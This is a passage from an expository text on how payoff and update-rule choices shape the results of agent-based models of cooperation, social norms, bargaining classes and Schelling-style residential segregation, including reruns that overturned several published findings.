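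The table assumes that every agent has the same number of neighbours. On a grid with edges, an agent in the middle may play eight neighbours and an agent in the corner only three. Adding 1 to every payoff then gives the middle agent 8 more points and the corner agent only 3, which can change who copies whom under any of these rules. For a language model, only experiments can show whether rescaling the payoffs in its prompt changes what it does.

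### Cooperation on a grid

In a well-mixed population, everyone faces the same mix of opponents. On a grid, some cooperators have mostly cooperators for neighbours, and some defectors have hardly anyone to exploit. In 1992 Martin Nowak and the ecologist Robert May showed that these local differences can sustain cooperation in a game where it would otherwise disappear. Their paper started a large literature, much of which took it as established that spatial structure helps cooperators.

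*Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, another chapter of the textbook by Izquierdo and colleagues, rebuilds the model. Each square of the grid holds one agent, who either always cooperates or always defects. Agents play once with each of their eight neighbours and with themselves, with R = 1, T = 1.85 and S = P = 0. They add up their payoffs, then all simultaneously adopt the strategy of whoever scored highest among their neighbours and themselves. The share of cooperators fluctuates around 0.318 for most starting conditions.

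Counting neighbours along a straight border between cooperators and defectors shows why. A cooperator on the border plays six games with cooperators, including one with itself, and scores 6. A defector just across the border meets three cooperators and scores 3T, which is 5.55 when T is 1.85. The defector switches because the cooperators opposite scored more, so the border moves toward the defectors. But a defector at the corner of a block surrounded by cooperators meets five of them and scores 9.25, which beats even the 9 that a cooperator earns deep inside a cluster. Cooperators therefore gain ground along straight edges and lose it at corners. Both happen only if T is between 1.8 and 2.

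Izquierdo and colleagues test the result in *Robustness and fragility* (2024), changing one assumption at a time:

| Change | Cooperators in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | About 32% |
| Agents pick a strategy at random 4% of the time | About 15% |
| Agents pick a strategy at random 5% of the time | About 3% |
| Agents do not play themselves | None, apart from a few leftover clusters |
| Agents update one after another | None |
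| P rises from 0 to 0.1 | None, apart from a few leftover clusters |

At 5% noise, random choices produce most of the remaining cooperators. The leftover clusters appear only if nearly everyone cooperates at the start, and a little noise removes them. In 1993, Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance reported the effect of updating agents one at a time.

Counting neighbours again explains two of these failures. Without self-play, the cooperator on the straight border scores 5 rather than 6, which is less than the defector's 5.55. If P is 0.1, the defector gains an extra 0.1 from each of six games against defectors and scores 6.15, which is more than the cooperator's 6. In both cases the border stops advancing. Any P above 0.075 is enough to stop it. Nowak and May's payoffs, with P equal to S, lie exactly on the line between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, so even a small change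 in P changes which game is being played.

The grid can still help cooperation when the temptation, T, is lower. Izquierdo and colleagues lowered T to 1.3 and made all the other changes together, with 5% noise, no self-play, updating one at a time and P at 0.1. More than half the agents still cooperated in the long run. This is consistent with the border calculation, in which the cooperator scores 5 and the defector 4.4. Cooperation on this grid is therefore fragile when T is 1.85 and fairly robust when it is 1.3, a difference that readers can easily miss if a summary mentions the grid but leaves out T.

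### The snowdrift game

In 2004 the biologists Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli asked whether a grid also helps cooperators in the snowdrift game. In this game, a snowdrift blocks the road between two drivers, who can each shovel or stay in the car. Suppose getting home is worth 4 points and clearing the road takes away 2 points. If both shovel, they share the work and get 3 each. If only one does, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0. In a well-mixed population, two thirds of the drivers end up shovelling.

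The same story can describe a different game if the payoffs change, though. If clearing the road costs 5 instead of 2, a driver who shovels alone ends up with −1 and would have done better to stay in the car. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) notes that high costs turn the snowdrift game into a prisoner's dilemma in this way.

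Hauert and Doebeli varied the ratio r = c/(2b − c), where b is the benefit of getting home and c is the cost of clearing the road. In a well-mixed population, the share of cooperators is 1 − r. On the grid, the share was higher than this when r was small and lower when r was moderate, and cooperators died out when r was large. So the grid usually reduced cooperation, in a game that favors cooperation more than the prisoner's dilemma does.

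They attributed the difference to the shapes that cooperators form. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators survive in compact clusters, where they mostly meet one another. In the snowdrift game, the best reply is to do the opposite of one's neighbours, so cooperators grow in thin branches, which defectors exploit from both sides. On EvoLudo, his website of interactive tutorials, Hauert calls the contrast between the two games very robust because it persists across different grid shapes and whether agents update together or one at a time.

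Roca and colleagues doubted this explanation. Nowak and May's payoffs lie on the border of the snowdrift game, and the payoffs don't change abruptly there. If payoffs alone determined whether cooperators form clusters or branches, it is hard to see why the grid's effect should reverse at that border. There was also conflicting evidence. In 1996 Doebeli and Timothy Killingback had found that a grid reduced the share of hawks, which amounts to more cooperation in the same kind of game. In 2005 Marko Sysi-Aho and colleagues used Hauert and Doebeli's payoffs but had agents choose their best reply to their current neighbours. Cooperation rose where Hauert and Doebeli had seen it fall, and vice versa.

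### A sweep across games

Roca and colleagues fixed R at 1 and P at 0, then varied S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05. The 1,681 combinations cover the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game, the stag hunt and the harmony game. They ran each game 100 times with 10,000 agents, and repeated the runs with different update rules and with four, six or eight neighbours. They also used random networks where agents had the same number of neighbours but no spatial layout, which shows whether an effect comes from the grid or from having few partners.

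On a grid with eight neighbours, the effect on cooperation compared with a well-mixed population was as follows:

| Update rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the best-scoring neighbour | More | More | Much more |
| Proportional imitation | Almost no effect | Less | Much more |
| Moran rule | Almost no effect | Little effect | Slightly more |

The conflicting results came from differences in both the payoffs and the update rule, though researchers had credited the payoffs alone. Nowak and May had agents copy the best scorer, as did Killingback and Doebeli, whereas Hauert and Doebeli used a form of proportional imitation. When the update rule is the same in both games, the effect of the grid changes smoothly across the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game.

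Copying the best scorer involves no chance, so a straight border of cooperators moves forward as a unit. Random imitation makes the border ragged and exposes cooperators to defectors. Even so, Roca (2009), in *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, mixed copying the best with a less demanding imitation rule and found that some imperfection can help cooperation. An earlier study had found that cooperation falls steadily as imitation becomes less exact.

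The stag hunt is the only dilemma in which the grid helped cooperation under every rule. Suppose cooperators start at 40% of the population and need more than half to win. In a well-mixed population they disappear. On a grid, chance leaves some neighbourhoods with 60% cooperators, and cooperation can spread from these until it fills the grid. This spread depends on overlapping neighbourhoods. When each agent has eight neighbours, about 43% of the pairs among them are also neighbours of each other, so a new cooperator usually has other cooperators next to it. When each agent has four, none of the pairs are, and the grid had much the same effect as a random network.

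Clumping has the opposite effect in the snowdrift game under proportional imitation. Cooperators stop increasing once the share of cooperators around them reaches x*. Because cooperators are somewhat clumped, this local share is higher than the share in the whole population, so the overall share settles below x*.

A network can act like a change in the payoffs. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Nowak studied random networks in which payoffs have only a slight influence on who copies whom. They found that the population evolves like a well-mixed one playing a modified game, with S raised by Δ and T lowered by the same amount. With Axelrod's payoffs, rescaled to T = 2 and S = −0.5, and eight neighbours, Δ is about 0.12 under the most favourable update rule they considered. That moves S to −0.38 and T to 1.88, which is still a prisoner's dilemma, so cooperation dies out. Cooperation can survive on such a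 network only if the original game is close enough to the border of the prisoner's dilemma for Δ to move it across.

The sweep also shows the effect of rescaling payoffs. Roca and colleagues ran the Fermi rule on the grid with noise levels of 0.1, 1 and 10. At the lowest level, the results resembled those for proportional imitation. At the highest, most of the grid's effect disappeared. Dividing all payoffs by 100 would have had the same effect as raising the noise from 0.1 to 10. Larger payoffs, or equivalently less noise, don't always favour cooperation on a network. *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas* (2009) reports that cooperation survives over the widest range of payoffs at minimal noise if overlapping triangles form a connected path across the network. On other networks, the range is widest with some noise.

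Roca and colleagues found that updating agents one at a time usually made little difference across the whole sweep, so it was less damaging than Huberman and Glance's example suggests. The main exception was a group of snowdrift games with high T and low S, when agents copied the best scorer. Huberman and Glance's game belongs to that group.

Hauert ran a similar sweep in 2002 and concluded that a grid often promotes cooperation, including in a small but important part of the prisoner's dilemma. He ran each simulation for 48 generations, while Roca and colleagues say that grids of that size need well over 1,000 to settle. Hauert warned that his method tends to overestimate the rarer strategy. Even so, he found that cooperators could hardly persist in the prisoner's dilemma under the Moran rule.

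Some of the disagreement is about which payoffs deserve attention. Doebeli and Hauert call the survival of cooperators in the spatial prisoner's dilemma "a robust phenomenon", but say it occurs only in a rather small region, where the cost of cooperating is low relative to its benefit. Roca and colleagues judge the effect by averaging over all the prisoner's dilemmas in their sweep, which gives every combination of S and T the same weight. If the cost of cooperation in nature is usually low relative to its benefit, that average understates how much a grid can help cooperators, but Hauert points out that even the order of the payoffs is often hard to establish in field studies and experiments.

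## What happened when published models of social norms were rerun with other payoffs?

In the games on a grid, four numbers set all of an agent's payoffs. Models of social norms usually need more, because someone has to enforce the norm and loses something by doing so. Axelrod published two such models in 1986, and other researchers have since rebuilt both and changed their payoffs.

### Axelrod's two models

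In the first model, the norms game, each of 20 agents gets one chance to defect in every round. An agent that defects gains 3 points, the temptation payoff, and each of the other 19 agents loses 1 point. Before each choice, the program draws a number S between 0 and 1 and tells it to the agent. S is the probability that any given other agent will see a defection. An agent that sees a defection may punish it, in which case the punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9.

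Each agent has two traits. It defects if its boldness is greater than S, and it punishes a defection it has seen with a probability equal to its vengefulness. The program stores each trait as three binary digits, which gives eight possible values from 0 to 1 in steps of one seventh. Both traits start at random values. After four rounds the agents reproduce, and each digit has a 1% chance of flipping when an agent is copied. Agents who scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Because this rule compares scores only with their average and spread, multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number would change nothing.

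The second model adds metanorms, which are norms about enforcing other norms. An agent who sees a defection but doesn't punish it may now be punished too. Each of the 18 remaining agents notices this failure to punish with the same probability S and, if it does, metapunishes with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. Axelrod reused the earlier payoffs, so an agent loses 2 points for metapunishing and 9 for being metapunished.

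Axelrod ran each model five times for 100 generations. In the norms game, two runs ended with nearly everyone defecting, and the other three ended with little boldness and varying amounts of vengefulness. He concluded that the norm would eventually collapse, because punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff and brings no direct benefit. With metanorms, all five runs ended with low boldness and high vengefulness. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

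### Longer runs

Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's norms and metanorms models and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. In the norms game, the norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had concluded. For the first 100 generations, the metanorms model also behaved as he had described. After that, the norm collapsed in more and more runs, and in the long run it was usually absent.

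Starting conditions did not matter in the long run either. Mutation can turn any population into any other in a single generation, so the long-run share of time that the model spends in each state is the same wherever it starts. *Axelrod's metanorms models* points out that this would not be true without mutation, because a population of identical agents would then never change.

Galán and Izquierdo answer the possible objection that no society keeps the same rules for a million generations by arguing that nobody knows how much real time a generation in the model represents. They also think the short run answers a less interesting question. It can show that metanorms delay a norm's collapse, which is fairly obvious without a model, but it can't show that they prevent it.

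### How large the penalties were

Penalties add up because everyone who sees a defection can punish it. An agent can earn the temptation payoff of 3 points once a round, but up to 19 others can then punish it by 9 points each, a total loss of 171 points. If all 19 others defect and the agent punishes none of them, 18 agents can metapunish it for each defection it left unpunished. That makes 342 metapunishments and a loss of 3,078 points in one round.

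Galán and Izquierdo therefore divided the two metanorm payoffs by ten, to 0.2 for metapunishing and 0.9 for being metapunished, and left the other payoffs unchanged. They considered these values more realistic and quoted Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuyuki Takahashi's observation that people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom at colleagues who fail to complain about the lateness. With the smaller payoffs, the norm collapsed quickly and did not recover.

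In their other payoff test, they restored the original metanorm payoffs and raised the temptation from 3 to 10. The norm now held in almost all runs, even though agents had more to gain by breaking it.

### Why more temptation helped

Suppose every agent always punishes. A defector gains 3 points and everyone else loses 1, so it moves 4 points ahead of the others. It can expect 19 × S punishments, which cost it 171S, while each of the others spends 2S on average to punish it. Defecting therefore improves its position only if 169S is less than 4, which means S must be below about 2.4%. Selection favours agents with roughly this boldness, who defect only when they are very unlikely to be seen.

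Now take an agent who happens to see one of these defections. Punishing it costs 2 points. If the agent lets it pass, 18 others may notice, but each has the same small chance of doing so. Among the defections that someone sees, S averages two thirds of the defectors' boldness b. The expected cost of letting one pass is thus 18 × 9 × ⅔b, or 108b. (Punishing also lowers the defector's score, which gives the punisher a small further advantage.)

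| Payoffs | Boldness that selection favours | Expected cost of letting a defection pass | Cost of punishing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's | 2.4% | 2.6 | 2 |
| Metanorm payoffs divided by ten | 2.4% | 0.26 | 2 |
| Temptation raised to 10 | 6.5% | 7.0 | 2 |

With Axelrod's payoffs, punishing is only slightly better than looking away. If boldness falls a little further, the few remaining defections become so hard to see that agents who never punish do better than those who do. Vengefulness then declines, which weakens the threat of metapunishment until defecting is advantageous again and the norm collapses. Dividing the metanorm payoffs by ten makes looking away the better choice from the start. A higher temptation keeps agents bold enough for others to notice their defections and to notice who fails to punish those defections. Galán and Izquierdo found that a lower penalty for defecting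 has much the same effect, for the same reason.

These sums are only a guide to the simulation, where boldness moves in steps of one seventh and can't be 2.4% or 6.5%. A similar calculation works for the values agents can have. In a population that never defects, an agent with a boldness of one seventh gets ahead of the others only if their average vengefulness is below about 33% with a temptation of 3, or about 91% with a temptation of 10. As long as nobody defects, vengefulness doesn't affect anyone's score, so it drifts at random. At the lower temptation, it can fall a long way before defecting gives an advantage, and by then there may be too few punishers left to restore the norm. At the higher temptation, defections return while most agents still punish.

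### Payoffs and everything else

The same drift explains why other changes to the model also mattered. At Axelrod's mutation rate, about one agent's traits change each generation, and an occasional bold mutant tests the norm. Galán and Izquierdo cut the rate to a tenth of that, so vengefulness had longer to drift between tests. They also tried three other selection rules that favour high scorers but involve more chance, which lets the population drift further in a single generation. One of these, the random tournament, repeatedly picks two agents and copies the one with the higher score.

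| Change to the metanorms model | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| None | Held in almost all runs at 100 generations, usually collapsed in the long run |
| Mutation rate cut from 1% to 0.1% | Collapsed much sooner and recovered less often |
| Selection by random tournament | Collapsed quickly, with almost no recovery |
| Metanorm payoffs divided by ten | Collapsed quickly and stayed collapsed |
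| Temptation raised from 3 to 10 | Held in almost all runs |

The two payoff tests kept Axelrod's mutation rate and selection rule and ran for 200,000 generations, so their results can't be due to a different selection rule or a short run. The table varies one feature at a time, so it doesn't show whether a temptation of 10 would also preserve the norm under the random tournament.

Even the treatment of ties made a difference, as it had in Edmonds and Hales's work on tags. When nobody defects, all the scores are equal, and Axelrod's description does not specify what happens then. Galán and Izquierdo copied every agent twice and removed half the copies at random. They note that another procedure could change the long-term results significantly.

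Galán and Izquierdo say their paper is not a critique of Axelrod, whose work they call many years ahead of its time, because nobody in 1986 had the computing power for such an analysis. A thousand runs of a million generations were certainly out of reach then, but it is less clear that testing other payoffs was. The norm collapsed quickly once the metanorm payoffs were smaller, so a few extra runs might have been enough to reveal the problem.

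Axelrod's result does not come only from his payoffs, though, because under those same payoffs the norm is much more likely to survive the first 100 generations with metanorms than without them. The reruns contradict the more general claim that metanorms can keep a norm in place. In this model, they do so over long periods only if metapunishment is severe and people break the norm often enough for others to catch those who tolerate it.

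### One punishment per offence

The physicist Pawel Sobkowicz had noticed the accumulating penalties two years earlier. In *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* (2003), he let only the first agent to notice a defection punish it. He also made the willingness to punish and the willingness to metapunish separate traits, whereas Axelrod had used a single trait for both.

In large populations where everyone could observe everyone else, the willingness to metapunish then fell to zero, because metapunishing lowers an agent's payoff and nobody is punished for failing to do it. A few mutants were still enough to police the whole population. The outcome depended on two comparisons: agents defected if the temptation was greater than the penalty, and they punished defectors if being metapunished would lower their payoff more than enforcing the norm would.

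A temptation of 10 and a penalty of 9 should destroy the norm by the first of these comparisons, yet Galán and Izquierdo saw it hold with these payoffs. In their version, up to 19 penalties can follow a single defection, so the total can still be far greater than the temptation. Using a single trait for both punishing and metapunishing also matters. They acknowledge that the norm would probably not last without a strong link between the two, since agents could obey it and leave enforcement to others. The surprising effect of temptation is therefore specific to Axelrod's model, and there is little reason to expect it in real societies unless the same people tend to do both kinds of punishing.

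Sobkowicz's simple rules became less reliable when agents could observe only a few neighbours. Some agents then defected even when the temptation was well below the penalty, because there was a fair chance that no neighbour would punish them.

Galán, Łatek and Mussavi Rizi (2011), in *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks*, kept Axelrod's payoffs and placed 50 agents on different networks. An agent could punish only those it was linked to, and could metapunish only if it was linked to both the defector and the agent that had failed to punish the defector. Their mathematical analysis suggests that a norm is more likely to last if the network contains many groups of three agents all linked to each other, and less likely if agents just have more links. Extra links give an agent more defectors to punish, and each punishment lowers its own payoff. Groups of three make it more likely that another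 agent will catch it when it doesn't punish. The network can therefore weaken or strengthen metanorms even when the payoffs stay the same.

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024) also ran the game with language models, using prompts that specified how bold and vengeful the agents should be. Groups high in both traits punished most.

### Dividing a pie

Norms can also determine who gets what. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, asked whether lasting inequality could develop among agents who are all equally capable and start without any norms. Two agents at a time divide a pie. Each demands 30%, 50% or 70% of it, and both get what they asked for unless the demands add up to more than 100%, in which case neither gets anything. An agent's payoff is therefore:

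| | Other demands 30 | Other demands 50 | Other demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand 30** | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Demand 50** | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **Demand 70** | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Agents remember what their last m opponents demanded and use the frequency of each demand as the probability that the next opponent will make it. They usually make the demand with the highest expected payoff, but with a small probability ε they pick one at random.

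If all agents look alike, the population tends towards one of two conditions. In one, the equity norm, everyone expects to share the pie equally and does. In the other, which Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state, agents demand either 30 or 70 and often clash or leave part of the pie unclaimed. Their average share is about a quarter of the pie, half of what they would get under the equity norm.

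The equity norm is the more stable of the two, but reaching it can take an extremely long time. With only ten agents, a memory of 13 and ε at 10%, a fractious population takes more than 100,000 periods on average to get there, and this time grows exponentially with both memory and population size. Axtell and colleagues argue that people can't have a million interactions each, so a state that lasts this long matters even if it eventually ends. Galán and Izquierdo drew nearly the opposite conclusion about time from Axelrod's model. The two positions are compatible because Axtell and colleagues claim only that inequality can last a long time, whereas the question about metanorms was whether they can prevent a norm from collapsing at all.

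Classes appear when agents carry an arbitrary but visible tag, dark or light, and keep separate memories of opponents with each tag. In one run with 50 agents of each type, the equity norm prevailed within each group after 225 periods, but dark agents demanded 70 from light agents, who had learned to accept 30. In another run, the dark agents shared equally among themselves and dominated the light agents, who also fought with one another. These states lasted so long, even in small populations, that the researchers did not try to measure their duration.

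### Rerunning the bargaining model

In *New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model* (2011), Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues rebuilt the model and confirmed much of it. Without tags, they found the same two conditions and the same growth in waiting times. With tags, they could produce discrimination both within and between groups.

At the original settings of 100 agents and a memory of 20, discrimination never emerged in the rerun, although the researchers had checked with Axtell that they were using the right decision rule. It emerged only after they reduced the population to 20 and the memory to 5. Axtell and colleagues had shown individual runs without reporting how often each outcome occurred, so their claim that classes can emerge survives, but the rerun does not support the stronger claim that classes are likely to emerge in populations of 100.

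The agents' starting memories may explain some of the difference. Axtell and colleagues started at least one of their runs without tags near the point where all three demands have the same expected payoff, while Poza and colleagues filled the memories at random. If each demand is equally common in an agent's memory, demanding 50 earns 33.3 on average, compared with 30 for the low demand and 23.3 for the high one. Random memories therefore initially favor the equity norm. If the low demand were worth 35 instead of 30, they would initially favor the low demand.

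Poza and colleagues varied the payoffs, but only in the model without tags. They tried nine payoff tables, with the low demand between 5 and 45 and the high demand making up the rest of the pie. The choice of table considerably changed how long a fractious population took to reach the equity norm, but their paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to the results section, the wait is longer when the three demands are far apart, but according to the conclusions, it is longer when the low demand is worth more, which brings the demands closer together.

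The direction is hard to predict because raising the low demand has two opposite effects. An agent prefers a low demand of 30 to demanding half when more than 40% of the opponents it remembers demanded the high share. If the low demand is 45, that threshold falls to 10%, so agents give in more readily. But the high demand is then worth only 55, so agents need to remember far fewer fair opponents to prefer asking for half over asking for more.

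Changing the decision rule had a clearer effect. Poza and colleagues had agents respond only to the most common demand in their memory, demanding 70 if it was 30, 50 if it was 50, and 30 if it was 70. Discrimination emerged much more often, and populations without tags were much less likely to go straight to the equity norm. Because this rule doesn't use the sizes of the payoffs, replacing 30 and 70 with 10 and 90, or with 45 and 55, would produce the same sequence of demands. So, at least under this rule, the emergence of classes doesn't depend on the shares that Axtell and colleagues chose.

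The size of the gap between the classes depends on the payoffs. Axtell and colleagues describe a dominant group that earns more than twice as much as the other, a ratio that comes from dividing the high demand of 70 by the low demand of 30. With demands of 55 and 45, the dominant group would have earned about 22% more than the other, and with demands of 95 and 5, it would have earned 19 times as much.

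## Does Schelling's segregation result depend on the shape of the residents' preferences?

In the best-known model of spatial segregation, by the economist Thomas Schelling, agents are either content or not, depending on who lives around them. They play no game and earn no points, so the modeller's payoff choice is a curve that gives the desirability of a home for each possible mix of neighbours. Two teams of sociologists have disagreed about whether the segregation comes from the particular curve Schelling used.

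### Schelling's board

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), Schelling placed 138 agents of two colours at random on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving about a third of the squares empty. An agent is content if at least half of its neighbours on the eight surrounding squares share its colour. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content. Each move changes the neighbourhoods the agent leaves and enters, so agents who were content may then have to move. On average, about half of an agent's neighbours shared its colour at the start, and about four fifths did once every agent was content.

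Schelling's agents ended up more segregated than their preferences required. Many regular patterns, such as alternating diagonal lines of the two colours, would give every agent a neighbourhood in which half the neighbours shared its colour. Schelling also tried the model on a line, where each agent counted four neighbours on either side. Alternating the colours would have satisfied all 70 agents, but they ended up in six clusters of about 12, and 30 of them had no neighbours of the other colour. He left out organised discrimination and differences in income, and did not claim that these mattered less than individual choice.

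Schelling's agents get a utility of 1 from a home if at least half their neighbours share their colour, and 0 otherwise. A neighbourhood with 49% of their own colour is therefore as bad to them as one with none, and a completely uniform neighbourhood is as good as an evenly mixed one. In *Dynamic models of residential segregation*, Grauwin, Goffette-Nagot and Jensen (2009) point out that no agent with this utility function strictly prefers segregation, but none is against it either, so they find it less surprising that segregation appears. If segregation appeared only with this function, the choice of payoffs would have built in the result.

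### Smooth preferences

The sociologists Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare tested this by giving agents other utility functions. The city that Bruch and Mare (2006), in *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, simulated has 250,000 homes, 15% of them vacant, and two groups of equal size. Each agent looks at the 24 homes around its own. The two groups start out evenly spread. At each step the program picks one agent at random, who chooses between its present home and all the vacant ones. The probability of choosing home j is

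P(j) = exp(β · F(qⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(β · F(qₖ))

where qⱼ is the share of the agent's own group around home j, F turns that share into desirability, and the sum runs over all available homes. The parameter β sets how much desirability counts compared with chance. If β is 0, the agent picks a home completely at random. As β grows, the agent becomes ever more likely to pick one of the most desirable homes available, and with a very large β it practically always does.

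With two options, this is the Fermi rule with β = 1/K, where K is the noise, so a modeller who sets β is also choosing the size of the payoffs.

Bruch and Mare compared Schelling's threshold function with a linear one, F(q) = q, in which each additional neighbour of one's own group makes a home slightly more desirable. They measured segregation with the index of dissimilarity, which is 0 if every district has the same mix as the whole city and 1 if no district contains both groups. With linear preferences and β at 1, the index levelled off at about 0.1. With Schelling's function, it reached 0.42 in their longer runs. A ten-step staircase function gave a result in between. Bruch and Mare concluded that "high levels of segregation occur only when individuals' preferences follow a threshold function". Since surveys suggested that people respond smoothly to changes in a neighbourhood's mix, they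 doubted that preferences alone could explain how segregated American cities are.

They called their explanation a cascade toward integration. Suppose a few white agents land by chance in a mostly black area and raise its white share from 10% to 12%. With linear preferences, the area becomes slightly more attractive to other white agents and slightly less attractive to black ones, so the next such move becomes more likely. With a threshold at 50%, the area is still worth 0 to white agents and 1 to black agents, so the first few moves have no further effect.

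Bruch and Mare's paper won three prizes. Its conclusion also depended on the claim that making preferences stronger did not affect segregation. They reported trying linear preferences with β from 5 to 55 and finding about the same low segregation as with β at 1.

### The rerun

Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2007), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, could not reproduce that result. Two versions of their model, written by different programmers in different languages, gave identical results. Linear preferences produced integration only when β was very low.

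They also objected to Bruch and Mare's description, in the 2006 paper, of agents with thresholds and β = 1 as having "a small probability" of moving to an area where they are in the minority. If half the vacant homes are on each side of the threshold, that probability is 1/(1 + e), or 27%, roughly midway between the 0% of Schelling's model and the 50% of a purely random choice. Van de Rijt and colleagues compared this behaviour to picking a neighbourhood by throwing darts at a map.

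The choice rule gives the following probabilities when only two homes are available:

| Probability of choosing | Threshold, β = 1 | Linear, β = 1 | Threshold, β = 55 | Linear, β = 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% own group over 30% | 73% | 60% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 80% own group over 60% | 50% | 55% | 50% | Almost 100% |

Agents with linear preferences barely respond to their neighbours when β is 1, but when β is 55 they respond to any difference in who their neighbours are. They will then leave a neighbourhood where their group has a comfortable majority for one where its majority is larger, which agents with thresholds have no reason to do.

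In the full simulation, both kinds of preference produced an index above 0.16 whenever β was 2 or more, and above 0.36 once β was more than 3. Bruch and Mare had described 0.16 as intermediate segregation and 0.36 as high. When β was above 5, linear preferences led to more segregation than thresholds did, and at a β of 55 their index was 0.17 higher. Van de Rijt and colleagues concluded that Bruch and Mare had the effect of thresholds backwards, except where choices were close to random.

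### Two neighbourhoods

To make sure that the mistake was not their own, the critics solved a small model from the appendix of the 2006 paper. Ten black and ten white agents live in two neighbourhoods, and at first each group has one to itself. Let m be the share of each group that lives in the neighbourhood where it started. Because the two groups mirror each other, m is also the share of its own group that an agent finds there. With linear preferences, each round of moves changes m as follows:

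m → exp(βm) / (exp(βm) + exp(β(1 − m)))

If β is 1, m falls from 1 to 0.731, 0.613 and then 0.557, and keeps falling towards 0.5, which is complete integration. In this case, the cascade happens as Bruch and Mare described.

At m = 0.5 both neighbourhoods are equally desirable, so m stays there whatever β is, unless something disturbs it. The slope of the map at 0.5 is β/2, so if chance raises m to 0.51, the deviation of 0.01 becomes about 0.01 × β/2 after one round. If β is less than 2, the deviation shrinks and integration returns, but if β is greater than 2, it grows until m settles at a new equilibrium. With β at 3, that equilibrium is about 0.93, since the two neighbourhoods then differ in desirability by 0.93 − 0.07 = 0.86, and 1/(1 + exp(−3 × 0.86)) is again about 0.93.

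Bruch and Mare had worked through the cascade only for β = 1, which is on the side of this change where neighborhoods integrate. They assumed that the cascade would also happen at β = 55.

The same model can be solved for thresholds. As long as m is above 0.5, the home neighbourhood is worth 1 and the other 0, so m goes to exp(β)/(exp(β) + 1) in one round and stays there. Starting from complete segregation, the two kinds of preference lead to these values:

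| β | Linear: share in own group's neighbourhood | Threshold: share in own group's neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 73% |
| 2 | 50% | 88% |
| 3 | 93% | 95% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |

The shape of the preferences matters a lot when β is 1 or 2 but hardly at all when it is 5. However, linear preferences never lead to more segregation than thresholds here. The critics' algebra therefore refutes the claim that segregation needs a threshold, but it doesn't support their own claim that smooth preferences produce more segregation. The only support for that claim came from the simulated city, where agents can move from one majority area to an even more uniform one.

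### Bruch and Mare's reply

Mare told the critics that he and Bruch had made an error, and showed them corrected results that matched the critics' own. In their published reply, *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation* (2008), Bruch and Mare explained that they had found a mistake in their code while preparing it for release. They withdrew their findings for higher values of β and accepted that smooth preferences lead to segregation if they are strong enough. They also withdrew their conclusion about real preferences, because the corrected program produced high segregation from Detroit residents' survey answers.

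They maintained that the form of preferences matters, and gave three reasons.

The same β does not mean the same strength of preference under both functions. In an example with ten neighbourhoods, half have 45% of an agent's own group and half have 55%. With β at 1, the variance of desirability is 0.278 under the threshold function and 0.003 under the linear one. In a nearly integrated city, agents with linear preferences therefore choose almost at random, while agents with threshold preferences still see a clear difference between neighbourhoods.

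Another is that chance moves accumulate under linear preferences when β is low, as in the cascade, whereas thresholds mostly prevent this.

When β is high, segregation also rises more slowly with thresholds than with linear preferences. Everyone with linear preferences keeps moving towards more uniform areas, whereas with thresholds only agents in a local minority add to segregation by moving, and there are fewer and fewer of them. Bruch and Mare ran both versions at β = 55 for at least 15 million steps. Segregation under linear preferences peaked after about 3 million steps, while segregation under thresholds kept rising and the gap narrowed. They concluded that the critics had found more segregation with linear preferences only because they stopped after one million steps.

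This is a good objection, and the two-neighbourhood model supports it. However, Bruch and Mare stopped their runs before the two versions had reached the same level, so their statement that both end there is partly a projection. The limit of one million steps was also their own. They had used it in 2006, when they considered it long enough to show the model's essential behaviour, and their critics copied it to make the results comparable.

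The two sides also disagreed about what the randomness represents. According to Bruch and Mare, it includes everything about a neighbourhood that the model leaves out, such as air quality or distance from the beach. Van de Rijt and colleagues had already answered that such things change slowly, so someone who moved for the beach would stay near it. In the simulation, agents draw new random values every time they choose, and an agent who has just moved somewhere unattractive is especially likely to leave again. The critics' description fits the program better, so a low β can't simply stand for people who care about other things besides their neighbours' group.

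### Agents who prefer a mixture

Van de Rijt and colleagues also simulated agents who like diversity. In their smooth version, desirability rises from 0 in a neighbourhood with none of one's own group to 1 at half, then falls to 0.25 in a completely uniform one. In their threshold version, all neighbourhoods with 25% to 75% of one's own group are equally desirable. At high values of β, the smooth version led to segregation and the threshold version to integration. They described these and the earlier results as a paradox of strong and weak preferences, in which weak preferences for one's own group can lead to integration and strong preferences for diversity can lead to segregation.

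Bruch and Mare replied that the apparent paradox came from a highly stylised function. The function peaks sharply, so a single arrival makes a perfectly mixed neighbourhood less than ideal for everyone in it. It is also lopsided, scoring a neighbourhood 0.85 if 60% of residents are from one's own group and 0.80 if 40% are. An agent is about 5% more likely to choose the first neighbourhood than the second when β is 1, but almost 16 times as likely when β is 55. Raising β was meant to strengthen the preference for diversity, but it also strengthens the small bias towards one's own group by the same factor.

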